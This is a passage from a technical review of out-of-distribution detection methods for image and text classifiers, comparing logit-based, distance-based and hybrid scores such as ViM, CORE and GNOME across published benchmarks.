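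To see how common this is in larger models, Li and colleagues trained an *oracle* on the representations from four ImageNet classifiers. The oracle is a linear classifier that learns from labelled examples of both ID and OOD representations, which a real detector would not have. Even the oracle could not clearly separate the two groups on difficult OOD datasets, and the paper calls its remaining error irreducible. That claim is too strong, because the oracle can only draw a flat boundary. In the three-number example, suppose OOD inputs lay near both class means except in their third number, which was equally often 6 or −6. A linear oracle could do no better than guessing, but the Mahalanobis score would detect nearly all of them.

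The oracle did at least show how much useful information the Mahalanobis score leaves unused. Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to ID and OOD representations together, and kept the number of directions that gave the best detection. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 percentage points on average and closed almost all of the gap to the oracle for the two vision transformers.

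Developers can't copy this method, because they don't have the OOD inputs in advance. The useful directions also differ between OOD datasets. Choosing the best 32 for ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside ImageNet's usual 1,000, made detection worse for textures and for photographs of plants and animals. The relative Mahalanobis score addresses the same problem using ID data alone, but on the vision transformers it barely improved on the plain score or did worse.

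Even the exact distribution of the ID data is not enough to determine how likely an input is to be OOD, because that also depends on how common such inputs are among OOD data. Li and colleagues give an example in which each input is represented by one number, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for ID data or 2 for OOD data. Scoring inputs by their true ID density gives an AUROC of 0.855. Treating larger values as more OOD gives 0.921, but this requires knowing on which side the OOD values lie. They found a similar conflict when they fitted a Gaussian model to the representations of an ImageNet classifier. As they moved the model's covariance matrix towards the identity matrix, it fitted the ID data worse but detected ImageNet-OOD better.

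### Where the logits fail

Li and colleagues also describe two kinds of failure specific to logit-based scores, which correspond to the ambiguous input and the confident OOD inputs in the table.

Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label can be right. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these photographs and confirmed that classifiers were much less certain about them than about other ID images. Logit-based scores barely separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD, with an AUROC of about 0.6. An intent classifier is likely to have the same difficulty with Banking77, where some intents overlap.

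Models also often classify OOD inputs with high confidence. In one test, a small network trained to distinguish cars from trucks classified dogs as trucks, almost as confidently as it did real trucks. Across 14 larger models and three OOD datasets, MSP had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%. Larger models did better but still made many mistakes. On ImageNet-OOD, FPR@95 was 83.2% for ResNet-18 and 56.2% for a very large vision transformer pre-trained on internet-scale data.

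Their one experiment on text used BART, a 2019 language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One OOD dataset, SNLI, has the same task and labels but takes its sentences from image captions. The other, QNLI, comes from questions about Wikipedia articles. FPR@95 was 95% to 96% on SNLI for all four logit-based scores, which is what random guessing would give. On QNLI it was between 82.6% and 88.4%. (The paper's text puts it above 92%, but its table gives these lower figures.)

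The SNLI result is weaker evidence than it looks. SNLI has the same classes as the training data, so this is a background shift, and the model may well label the captions correctly. Li and colleagues say that for such mild shifts, developers may prefer a model that handles the new inputs well to one that flags them. The QNLI result is more troubling because the model's three labels do not fit that task.

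### How much of this applies to text

Li and colleagues show that a model's logits and the distance of an input's features from the training data can both fail to indicate whether the input is out of distribution. How often they fail depends heavily on what the model learned before it saw the task labels. The network that confused dogs with cats had learned only to separate three classes, whereas BERT and RoBERTa learn from large amounts of general text before anyone fine-tunes them on banking requests. A question about sports teams can therefore have a distinctive representation, even though classifying banking requests doesn't require one.

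This fits Ren and colleagues' result on CLINC150, where the relative Mahalanobis score already worked well before BERT was fine-tuned. The pretrained model already has some of this information, though fine-tuning can remove part of it, as the next section describes.

Li and colleagues compared 54 image models and found that pre-training on a larger ImageNet collection sharply improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but hardly changed classification accuracy. The OOD images came from that same larger collection, so the models had already been trained on similar images. They acknowledge that this "softens the misspecification" but treat it as an edge case. It may be closer to the normal case for language models, because their pre-training text covers most subjects a customer might bring up.

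Benchmark results for text are often good too, at least for far OOD. In *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa on news headlines from seven topics. A nearest-neighbour score detected IMDB film reviews with an AUROC of 0.998, but headlines on ten other topics with an AUROC of only 0.801. Li and colleagues' objection therefore applies most strongly to near OOD, where training may not have rewarded keeping the features that separate new classes from old ones.

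The most natural alternative, adding a class for "anything else" like the 151st intent for out-of-scope requests, can also miss OOD inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network on photographs with keyboards and porcupines as the known classes, and cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as OOD, but not hamsters or mice, which are more like the known classes.

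### ViM: adding a residual to the energy

The derivation suggests a remedy for the logits: take the energy and subtract something that grows when h is unusual in directions the logits ignore. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, do this for image classifiers. Their method, whose name stands for virtual-logit matching, works as follows:

1. Move the origin of the representation space to a point where all the logits are zero. This removes the constants b_k.
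2. Find the D directions in which the training representations vary most, measured from the new origin. For a new input, the *residual* r is the part of its representation that lies outside these directions.
3. Multiply the length of r by a constant α. The result is the logit of an invented "OOD class". The constant is chosen so that, on the training data, this virtual logit equals the largest real logit on average.
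4. Apply softmax to all the logits, including the virtual one. The probability of the invented class is the OOD score.

Wang and colleagues show that this ranks inputs in the same order as a simpler formula. With the sign flipped so that higher means more in-distribution, it is

ViM(x) = energy(x) − α‖r‖

ViM's score closely resembles the formula for log p(h), which subtracts ½ hᵀS⁻¹h from the energy. ViM replaces that term with the plain length of h's component in the directions where the training data vary least.

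In the three-number example with D = 2, the residual is the size of the third number and α is about 2.6. The typical input scores 2.0 and the ambiguous one 0.7, which is well within the ID range. The OOD input at (4, 0, 6) drops to −13.8, so ViM catches it. But ViM also rejects the harmless change of style, which scores −5.9. And it misses the input at (12, 0, 0), whose residual is zero and whose score is 10.0, the highest of all. (This last failure probably matters less in a transformer such as BERT, where normalisation limits the length of h.)

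On real images, the two parts of ViM do have different strengths. These are AUROCs for BiT, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet:

| Score | Textures | Plants and animals (iNaturalist) | Average of four OOD datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.811 | 0.845 | 0.785 |
| Length of residual | 0.977 | 0.768 | 0.841 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.973 | 0.857 | 0.866 |
| ViM | 0.989 | 0.893 | 0.909 |

The residual works much better than energy on textures, energy works better on plants and animals, and ViM beats both in each case. Two other methods, including one based only on softmax probabilities, beat ViM on plants and animals. Wang and colleagues suggest that these images have small residuals, so ViM gains less from using them.

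On a vision transformer with broader pre-training, ViM had an average AUROC of 0.962, compared with 0.960 for Mahalanobis and 0.949 for energy. Combining the scores gains little when they already work well separately.

### CORE: the direction of the residual

*CORE* instead splits h into a component along the predicted class's weight vector and a residual orthogonal to it. It measures whether the residual points in the direction expected for that class, whereas ViM measures the length of its own residual.

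Before deployment, CORE averages the residuals of each class's training examples to find their typical direction. For a new input, it computes the cosine similarity between the input's residual and the predicted class's typical direction. It then standardises this cosine and the energy with their means and standard deviations on ID data, and adds the two. A very low value of either can therefore mark an input as OOD. For the banking classifier, CORE would need to store only 77 vectors and four constants, far less than a covariance matrix or a full set of training vectors.

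The residual is perpendicular only to the weights of the predicted class, so it still affects the logits of the other classes, and energy uses all the logits. In the three-number example, an input assigned to the first class has h₂ in its residual, yet h₂ determines the second logit. The paper's argument that the two parts fail almost independently because they come from perpendicular parts of h therefore doesn't hold. The measured correlation between the two parts was 0.30 in one setting and 0.40 in another, so they aren't independent, but the correlation is weak enough for combining them to help.

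The combination helped in all five of the paper's settings, two networks trained on CIFAR-100 and three on ImageNet. Average AUROC was 0.806 for energy alone, 0.813 for the residual's direction alone and 0.849 for their sum.

How CORE compares with other methods depends on how much training data they can use. In the main experiments, every method that needed ImageNet data received only 1% of it, about 13 images per class. The paper also reports results on ImageNet with all the data. Combining those with its CIFAR-100 results, which always use the full training set, gives a different winner:

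| Score | Average AUROC, 1% of ImageNet data | Average AUROC, all ImageNet data |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.806 | 0.806 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.727 | 0.811 |
| ViM | 0.816 | 0.821 |
| Mahalanobis on length-normalised vectors | 0.836 | 0.842 |
| ComboOOD | 0.805 | 0.858 |
| CORE | 0.849 | 0.853 |

ComboOOD adds a Mahalanobis score to a nearest-neighbour score and uses no logits. With all the data, ComboOOD's average is slightly higher than CORE's because of its large lead on CIFAR-100, but CORE does better on the ImageNet models. So CORE's clearest advantage is that it needs few examples. This could make it suitable for intent classifiers, which often have few training sentences per class, but the paper tests only images.

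### What hybrids can't recover

Li and colleagues tested ViM and their own hybrid, which adds the standardised MSP and Mahalanobis scores. Both improved detection for many models on textures, but neither consistently outperformed MSP or Mahalanobis alone on ImageNet-OOD or on plants and animals.

They argue that a hybrid inherits the limits of its parts. This must be true for the last row of the table, because a hybrid is still a function of h. *CORE* reports a milder version of this problem. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and the closely related CIFAR-10 as OOD data, CORE had an AUROC of 0.774, lower than the 0.792 for energy alone. According to the paper, the residuals of such similar images share the same directions.

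Hybrids can still catch OOD inputs whose representations differ from ID ones in a way that only one of the two scores detects, as ViM does at (4, 0, 6). But they can't distinguish unusual directions that matter from those that don't, so adding a distance score can also add its false alarms.

### Hybrids tested on text

Baran and colleagues included ViM in their comparison of eight detectors on RoBERTa. These are some of the AUROCs for the model trained on seven topics of news headlines:

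| OOD texts | MSP | Energy | Nearest neighbour | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines on other topics | 0.742 | 0.776 | 0.801 | 0.799 |
| Tweets | 0.748 | 0.848 | 0.929 | 0.892 |
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 0.842 | 0.926 | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 0.966 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.906 |
| Reviews of businesses (Yelp) | 0.953 | 0.986 | 0.995 | 0.929 |

ViM did better than energy on the first three datasets, so its residual added information. But the nearest-neighbour score, which uses no logits, beat ViM on all five. On the full film reviews and the Yelp reviews, ViM was even worse than MSP. Texts in these two datasets are long, averaging 231 and 133 words, while the training headlines average ten. Baran and colleagues used the settings recommended in the original image papers, and a different number of directions D might have worked better for text. ViM also did better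 in their tests with 20 Newsgroups, where it had the best results for some pairs of topics.

Other hybrids for text aim to withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong, whether or not the input is OOD. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) describes one from 2023 called HUQ (hybrid uncertainty quantification), which uses Mahalanobis distance to catch unfamiliar inputs and the probability of the predicted class to catch ambiguous ones. For this purpose, rejecting the ambiguous input at (2, 2, 0), as MSP does, is the right decision, because the classifier has only a 50% chance of labelling it correctly. Combining the scores makes more sense here than in pure OOD detection, since each covers a separate cause of error.

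Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts*, tested HUQ and a new version, HUQ-2, on fine-tuned transformers. They measured how much accuracy improved as the system withheld its most uncertain predictions, up to half of them. On their scale, 0 is no better than withholding predictions at random, and 1 is as good as knowing which ones are wrong. (For medical codes, they used a similar measure based on the F1 score instead of accuracy.)

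| Task | MSP | Mahalanobis | HUQ-2 with Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting death from hospital notes | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Assigning medical codes | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Diagnosis from outpatient records | 0.40 | −0.06 | 0.40 |
| Anxiety, from letters | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Anxiety, from descriptions | −0.29 | 0.11 | −0.16 |

In the first two tasks, where MSP and Mahalanobis performed about equally well, HUQ-2 clearly improved on both. On the outpatient records, Mahalanobis was useless and the combination only matched MSP. Replacing Mahalanobis with another density-based score, which reached 0.17 on its own, raised the original HUQ to 0.47. On the two anxiety datasets, MSP was useless or worse, and the combination did worse than Mahalanobis alone. A weak score can evidently make a hybrid worse, although the anxiety results varied a lot between runs, so the exact differences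 are uncertain.

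## Encoder models: how fine-tuning and the kind of shift change the ranking

Two findings about RoBERTa seem to contradict each other. In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) concluded that fine-tuning is crucial for distance-based detection. In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) got near-perfect detection from distances in a RoBERTa model they had not fine-tuned.

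Findings that fine-tuning helps distance-based scores and findings that it hurts them can both be right because they concern different kinds of shift. Fine-tuning helps these scores recognise new classes from a familiar domain, but makes them worse at recognising texts from another domain or source. On the same fine-tuned encoder, logit-based scores usually do worse than distance-based ones.

### From one domain cluster to many class clusters

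Fine-tuning moves sentence embeddings in a different direction for each class to raise the correct class's logit above the others.

Uppaal and colleagues measured this on 20 Newsgroups. The table gives average angles, and an epoch is one pass through the training data:

| RoBERTa model | Between two class means | Between a message and its class mean | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.5° | 4.3° | 5.3% |
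| After 1 epoch | 89.8° | 24.3° | 79.1% |
| After 10 epochs | 92.2° | 14.3° | 85.8% |

Before fine-tuning, the embeddings of all the newsgroup messages point in nearly the same direction, and the classes overlap. Texts from another domain form a separate cluster, so they are easy to detect by distance. Fine-tuning splits the newsgroup cluster into 20, one for each class. Messages now lie further from their class mean than before, so the clusters are tight only compared with the gaps between them. Uppaal and colleagues observe that OOD texts now tend to fall in these gaps, near the classes they most resemble.

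Fine-tuning reinforces only information that helps predict the label. If long and short texts are equally common in every class, length doesn't help, and later updates may erase it from h.

### New intents from a familiar domain

Podolskiy and colleagues compared MSP with the Mahalanobis score on CLINC150, ROSTD and SNIPS, three datasets of requests to an assistant. ROSTD has 12 known classes, and its OOD sentences are mostly subjective, vague or over-emotional. SNIPS has only seven intents, so the researchers held some out at random and kept about 75% of the data as ID.

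They fine-tuned RoBERTa on each collection. For comparison, they trained a convolutional network (CNN) on GloVe vectors, which represent each word by a single vector regardless of context. These are average AUROCs over ten runs:

| Dataset | CNN, MSP | CNN, Mahalanobis | RoBERTa, MSP | RoBERTa, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 0.941 | 0.952 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
| ROSTD | 0.952 | 0.981 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
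| SNIPS | 0.937 | 0.871 | 0.953 | 0.976 |

With RoBERTa, Mahalanobis beat MSP on all three datasets, and on CLINC150 it lowered FPR@95 from 12.5% to 7.3%. With the CNN, it won on two datasets but clearly lost on SNIPS, so a weaker encoder can reverse the ranking. The CNN's Mahalanobis result on SNIPS had a standard deviation of 0.094, compared with 0.023 for MSP. The choice of held-out intents probably matters a great deal there. Podolskiy and colleagues mention a difficult case in which finding screenings is a known intent and finding creative works is held out.

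They explain RoBERTa's success by the positions of the class means. On CLINC150, the 150 class means were almost perpendicular to one another, with an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.00, and their lengths varied by only about 1%. Requests had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with their own class mean. The CNN's class means were less distinct, with an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.35.

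ID requests therefore lie close to a space of about 150 dimensions, far fewer than h has. They hardly vary in the remaining directions, so even a small deviation there adds a lot to the Mahalanobis distance. Podolskiy and colleagues found that OOD requests deviated in these directions in the fine-tuned RoBERTa, but not in the CNN or in RoBERTa before fine-tuning. Euclidean distance also worked much worse than Mahalanobis distance.

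Ren and colleagues had found the opposite on images, where OOD inputs stood out only in the directions of greatest variance. This may be why their relative Mahalanobis score, which removes noise from the other directions, did not improve detection with a fine-tuned BERT on CLINC150.

A model can cluster requests tightly by class and still be poor at detecting out-of-distribution ones. In the SNIPS split that Podolskiy and colleagues examined, the average cosine similarity between a request and its class mean was 0.99 for the CNN and 0.98 for RoBERTa. The CNN still had the worse Mahalanobis results overall. It had to learn how words combine from the labelled requests alone, and training on a handful of intents does little to make it represent what distinguishes a new one.

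RoBERTa with Mahalanobis still made mistakes on requests closely related to known intents. It accepted "read my friend's text message" because CLINC150 has an intent for sending texts. Some apparent errors came from the dataset, which labels a request for today's weather forecast as OOD although weather is a known intent.

### Texts from another domain

Uppaal and colleagues tested the opposite case, in which OOD texts come from other datasets. They used a RoBERTa model without fine-tuning to compute reference vectors for 20 Newsgroups, then tested detection on seven other datasets, including image captions, news headlines and CLINC150's out-of-scope requests. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 1.000 and an FPR@95 of 0% on six of them, and 0.990 and 1.2% on the seventh, the IMDB film reviews. After ten epochs of ordinary fine-tuning, FPR@95 rose to between 8.7% and 28.5%.

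But these pairs are unusually easy. Newsgroup messages have a distinctive layout and average 289 tokens, while most of the other texts are far shorter. The IMDB reviews, which average about 230 tokens, were the only set that the detector didn't separate perfectly, so length and layout may explain part of the result.

Chen and colleagues ran a similar test with 20 Newsgroups or SST-2 as the ID data and sentences from unrelated tasks as the OOD data. Without fine-tuning, Mahalanobis had an average FPR@95 of 0.01% for 20 Newsgroups but 35.8% for SST-2. The SST-2 result is too weak to call "near perfect", although fine-tuned Mahalanobis (48.8%) and MSP (70.0%) did worse.

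The pre-trained model also can't classify the ID texts. When Uppaal and colleagues froze the encoder and trained only the classification layer, accuracy on 20 Newsgroups reached about 61% after 100 epochs, compared with 86% after ten epochs of full fine-tuning. Developers who want both good classification and the pre-trained distances therefore have to run two versions of the model.

### The amount of fine-tuning

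Uppaal and colleagues also recorded all four scores after every epoch. The table shows AUROCs for a far-OOD pair, a background shift and a near-OOD pair. RTE contains sentences for judging whether one statement follows from another. The news data are headlines, with some topics held out as OOD.

| ID and OOD data | Epochs | MSP | Energy | Nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
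| 20 Newsgroups, RTE (far) | 0 | none | none | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| | 1 | 0.757 | 0.849 | 0.934 | 0.961 |
| | 10 | 0.833 | 0.853 | 0.922 | 0.945 |
| IMDB, SST-2 | 0 | none | none | 0.967 | 0.996 |
| | 1 | 0.699 | 0.675 | 0.894 | 0.951 |
| | 10 | 0.781 | 0.794 | 0.865 | 0.893 |
| News topics (near) | 0 | none | none | 0.816 | 0.550 |
| | 1 | 0.739 | 0.810 | 0.927 | 0.829 |
| | 10 | 0.844 | 0.866 | 0.924 | 0.887 |

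In every row for a fine-tuned model, both distance-based scores beat both logit-based ones. But MSP improved between the first and tenth epochs on all three pairs, and the gap between it and the better distance-based score shrank by roughly half. Experiments with brief fine-tuning will therefore tend to show a larger advantage for distance-based scores than experiments with longer fine-tuning.

The ranking of the detectors changes if the distances come from the pre-trained model. On the held-out news topics, MSP on the model fine-tuned for ten epochs had an AUROC of 0.844, while Mahalanobis on the pre-trained model had 0.550. This is where Podolskiy and colleagues' conclusion applies: a distance-based detector needs representations that separate the classes to recognise a new class from the same domain.

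Uppaal and colleagues recommend stopping fine-tuning early. On IMDB, this would barely reduce accuracy, which rose only from 93.8% to 93.9% between the first and tenth epochs. Over the same period, Mahalanobis's FPR@95 on SST-2 rose from 25.4% to 61.8%. On 20 Newsgroups, stopping after one epoch would leave accuracy almost seven percentage points lower. It would also make Mahalanobis worse at detecting new classes from the same domain.

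The training set-up may change MSP's results even when accuracy is very high. On ROSTD, Podolskiy and colleagues' RoBERTa had an AUROC of 0.993 with MSP, but Chen and colleagues' had only 0.754, although it classified 99.2% of ID requests correctly. Mahalanobis distance scored almost the same in both papers, at 0.998 and 0.997, so MSP trailed it by 0.005 in the first and 0.243 in the second. Podolskiy and colleagues tuned their training settings for each dataset, while Chen and colleagues used the same settings throughout, but neither paper shows that this caused the difference in MSP's results.

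### What fine-tuning discards

Chen and colleagues tested RoBERTa before and after fine-tuning on eight pairs of datasets, four for each kind of shift. For background shift, they paired short film reviews with long ones (SST-2 and IMDB) and tweets with Wikipedia comments, using each dataset once as ID and once as OOD. For semantic shift, they held out news topics or intents. These are average FPR@95 values:

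| Score | Representation | Background shift | Semantic shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | fine-tuned | 88.9% | 56.9% |
| Energy | fine-tuned | 89.1% | 54.2% |
| Mahalanobis | fine-tuned | 81.0% | 33.9% |
| Nearest neighbour | fine-tuned | 81.0% | 32.8% |
| Mahalanobis | pre-trained | 29.9% | 70.7% |
| Nearest neighbour | pre-trained | 28.7% | 63.9% |

Fine-tuning halved the Mahalanobis detector's errors on semantic shift but nearly tripled them on background shift. After fine-tuning, distances were still better than logits on average for background shift, but almost all of this advantage came from the pair with IMDB as ID data, where FPR@95 was 47.8% for Mahalanobis and 79.2% for MSP. On the other three pairs, the two differed by less than 1.5 percentage points, and both wrongly accepted about 90% or more of the OOD texts.

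To find out what the model had lost, Chen and colleagues used *probes*, small classifiers that predict a property of a sentence from h. One predicted the sentence's length, and the other whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. As they fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2, both probes and the detection of IMDB reviews became less accurate, while sentiment accuracy tended to rise. IMDB reviews average 230 tokens and SST-2 reviews 19, so information about length would be very useful for telling them apart.

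To test whether the lost information caused the poorer detection or was only correlated with it, Chen and colleagues tried three ways to preserve more of the pre-trained representation. The most effective was to train the classification layer alone first, then the whole model. This lowered Mahalanobis's FPR@95 on background shift from 81.0% to 60.3%, but raised it on semantic shift from 33.9% to 41.6%. The results support their explanation, because preserving more of the pre-trained information improved detection of background shift but worsened detection of semantic shift.

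The benchmark may overstate how well the pre-trained model detects a change of source. With SST-2 as ID data, the model accepted only 0.01% of IMDB reviews as ID, but word count alone could also separate many of these texts. Tweets and Wikipedia comments are closer in length, averaging 17 and 68 tokens, and FPR@95 for this pair was much higher, at 44.4% with tweets as ID data and 73.7% with comments.

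The pre-trained model's weakness on semantic shift also depends partly on which vector represents the text. The figures above use the classification token. When Chen and colleagues averaged the token vectors from the first and last layers, Mahalanobis's FPR@95 on semantic shift fell from 70.7% to 47.5%, lower than MSP's 56.9%. On background shift, it rose from 29.9% to 36.0%. MSP's advantage over pre-trained distances on new classes therefore doesn't hold for every choice of vector.

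BERT and the larger version of RoBERTa showed the same trade-off between the two shifts, but their pre-trained representations were much less effective on background shift, with FPR@95 around 60%. A larger encoder isn't necessarily a better detector. Podolskiy and colleagues found that larger models worked better on CLINC150, but they fine-tuned their models and tested them on new intents.

### Likelihood is not distance

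Arora, Huang and He had already pointed out the difference between the two shifts in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*. They compared calibration methods, such as MSP, with density estimation on 14 pairs of datasets. Density estimation did better on background shift, and calibration methods did better on semantic shift.

Their density estimate is the likelihood of a text under a language model. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on the ID texts and used its *perplexity*, which measures how poorly the model predicts each token from the ones before it:

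perplexity(x) = exp(−(1/t) Σ_i log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}))

Here t is the number of tokens. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. A query with a new banking intent usually has familiar words and grammar, so GPT-2 can predict its tokens well even though none of the known labels fits. An unfamiliar style makes the tokens harder to predict.

This score doesn't compare h with the training representations, so the experiment can't be used to rank distance-based scores against logit-based ones. It does show that results for different shifts should be kept separate.

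Chen and colleagues found that perplexity was better than MSP on background shift, with an average AUROC of 0.743 against 0.655, but worse on semantic shift, with 0.610 against 0.778. Fine-tuned Mahalanobis was close to perplexity on background shift, at 0.723, but far ahead of it on semantic shift, at 0.885.

Likelihood isn't reliable on every background shift either. With tweets as ID data and Wikipedia comments as OOD data, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.346, worse than random guessing. GPT-2 evidently assigned lower perplexity to many of the comments than to the tweets, even after training on tweets.

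### Training for tighter clusters

If compact classes help distance-based detection, developers could train for them directly. *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, by Zhou, Liu and Chen, proposes doing this for text by adding a contrastive loss to the ordinary classification loss, and tests two versions of the method.

The supervised contrastive loss compares the directions of sentences in a training batch. For sentence i and another sentence p of the same class, it is

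−log [exp(z_i · z_p / τ) / Σ_a exp(z_i · z_a / τ)]

Here z is h divided by its length, τ is a temperature and the sum covers all the other sentences in the batch. Suppose τ is 0.3 and the batch contains one other sentence of the same class, with a cosine of 0.9, and one of a different class, with a cosine of 0.5. The loss is 0.23. If training lowers the second cosine to 0, the loss falls to 0.05.

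The margin-based loss uses squared distances between the original vectors. It pulls sentences of the same class together and pushes sentences of different classes apart only until their distance exceeds that of the most distant same-class pair in the batch.

In Chen and colleagues' tests, the margin-based loss lowered Mahalanobis's average FPR@95 on background shift from 81.0% to 51.7%, but raised it slightly on semantic shift, from 33.9% to 37.6%. Most of the improvement came from the film reviews, and FPR@95 remained above 96% with Wikipedia comments as ID data. The supervised contrastive loss slightly worsened the average on both kinds of shift.

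The best loss also depends on which distance the detector uses. Uppaal and colleagues tested Zhou and colleagues' method, which trains for tighter clusters, with 20 Newsgroups as ID data. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it lowered Mahalanobis's FPR@95 on four of seven OOD datasets but made the nearest-neighbour score worse on six. On image captions, FPR@95 fell from 17.5% to 0.5% with Mahalanobis but rose from 26.4% to 85.1% with the nearest-neighbour score.

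### How far the benchmarks agree

Baran and colleagues also separated the two kinds of shift in their comparison of detectors on fine-tuned RoBERTa models. For semantic shift, they trained on newsgroups about computers, politics or sports and used the other two subjects as OOD data. For background shift, they trained on one of three sets of reviews (IMDB, SST-2 or Yelp) and tested on the others. Averaging over the six pairs for each shift gives these AUROCs:

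| Shift | MSP | Energy | Nearest neighbour | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Background | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

Energy improves on MSP for semantic shift but not for background shift, where the scores that use distances or residuals have a much larger advantage. The semantic pairs are fairly easy because computers and sports have quite different vocabularies. All four scores did much worse on the held-out news topics.

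Baran and colleagues found a much larger benefit from distances on background shift than Chen and colleagues did. One pair appears in three of the studies, with IMDB as ID data and SST-2 as OOD data, always on a fine-tuned RoBERTa:

| Study | MSP | Energy | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baran and colleagues | 0.853 | 0.843 | 0.978 |
| Chen and colleagues | 0.741 | 0.728 | 0.861 |
| Uppaal and colleagues, 10 epochs | 0.781 | 0.794 | 0.865 |

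The figures differ a lot, but the nearest-neighbour score has a clear lead in each. With SST-2 as the ID data and IMDB as the OOD data, its lead over MSP is smaller, at 0.872 against 0.832 in Baran and colleagues' test and 0.720 against 0.679 in Chen and colleagues'. So the ranking on this pair is more reproducible than any particular AUROC. The training procedures differed in several ways, including training length, and these experiments can't separate the effects of these differences.

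Baran and colleagues also replaced each ID headline with random words from other headlines in the same category. People would recognise the result as nonsense, but the best detector, nearest neighbour, had an AUROC of only 0.676, and MSP had 0.590. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning makes swapped words harder to detect from h. A headline classifier can often recognise the topic from the words in any order.

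### Training recipes in image models

More recent image studies vary the training in a more controlled way. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 versions of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes. It tested 21 post-hoc detectors on eight OOD datasets.

Detection improved with classification accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the standard training recipe (rank correlation 0.38). Above that, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.08). Some of the most accurate recipes blend training images or apply other strong regularisation. Krumpl and colleagues report that these recipes compress the representations and make the largest logits more alike, so ID and OOD scores overlap more.

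This degraded scores that rely on the model's output or on particular patterns of activation more than it degraded scores based on geometry. But GEN, which is computed from the softmax probabilities, hardly declined at high accuracy, so the study doesn't show that every distance-based score is more robust than every logit-based one.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared a convolutional network trained from scratch with a fine-tuned vision transformer. On the convolutional network, energy and maximum logit were among the best scores for near OOD, while scores that use class means, neighbours or decision boundaries did best on inputs further from the training data. On the transformer, the most consistent scores were GradNorm, which measures gradients in the classification layer, and a score for how well the main patterns in the training representations can reconstruct h.

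They relate this to *neural collapse*, an arrangement that can appear late in training. Each class's representations shrink towards their mean, the class means spread out evenly, and each class's weights line up with its mean. The convolutional network was close to this arrangement when trained on 200 classes, and comparing h with the class means worked well. The fine-tuned transformer was further from it and kept more of its pre-trained structure, so class means described its representations less well.

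The near-OOD result for the convolutional network differs from the text results, in which distances on fine-tuned RoBERTa usually beat energy on new classes. RoBERTa's pre-training plausibly explains the difference, since the convolutional network learns only from its labelled images. But the studies also differ in their data, detectors and metrics, so we can't tell from this comparison whether pre-training is the cause.

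### Using both representations

Since developers rarely know which shift to expect, Chen and colleagues combine the distances from the pre-trained and fine-tuned models. Their score, GNOME, standardises each Mahalanobis distance D with its mean m and standard deviation s on ID validation texts, then averages the two:

GNOME(x) = −½ [(D_pre − m_pre) / s_pre + (D_ft − m_ft) / s_ft]

For example, if a text's distance is 3 standard deviations above the mean in the pre-trained model and at the mean in the fine-tuned one, averaging the two gives a score of −1.5. The text still looks unusual, but only half as unusual as it does in the pre-trained model alone.

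GNOME had an average FPR@95 of 36.9% on background shift and 36.1% on semantic shift. On each, it came close to the better of its two parts, and using it doesn't require knowing the kind of shift in advance. Combining the Mahalanobis scores of two separately fine-tuned models gave an average of 56.1% over all eight pairs, compared with GNOME's 36.5%, so GNOME's two representations evidently contain different information, and its improvement doesn't come only from running two models.

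GNOME requires storing a second model and running both on every input. This may not be worthwhile if the main risk is requests for unsupported services. On CLINC150, GNOME had an FPR@95 of 14.9%, while Mahalanobis distance on the fine-tuned model alone had 12.3%.

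## Decoder language models: two studies that disagree

Cho and colleagues found that the energy score detects OOD requests better than distances do on GPT-2 and GPT-J. Liu and colleagues (not the group that proposed the energy score) found that distances do better on LLaMA. The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions do. For models of 6 to 7 billion parameters tested on unseen banking intents, the energy score's AUROC is 0.003 higher than the cosine score's in the first study and 0.034 lower in the second.

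### The last token and the label word

GPT-2, GPT-J and LLaMA are decoder models, which learn to predict the next token. They have no classification token, so both studies use the last token's vector as h. For "I lost my card yesterday", this is the vector at "yesterday". Pre-training shaped it to predict what comes next, perhaps a full stop, rather than to summarise the request.

Class scores must also come from a new source, because a decoder's output layer scores vocabulary tokens, not intents. Cho and colleagues add a classification layer, as developers do with BERT, and train it together with a small number of extra parameters inside the model. One way to add these parameters is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a weight matrix and adds to it the product of two thin trainable matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

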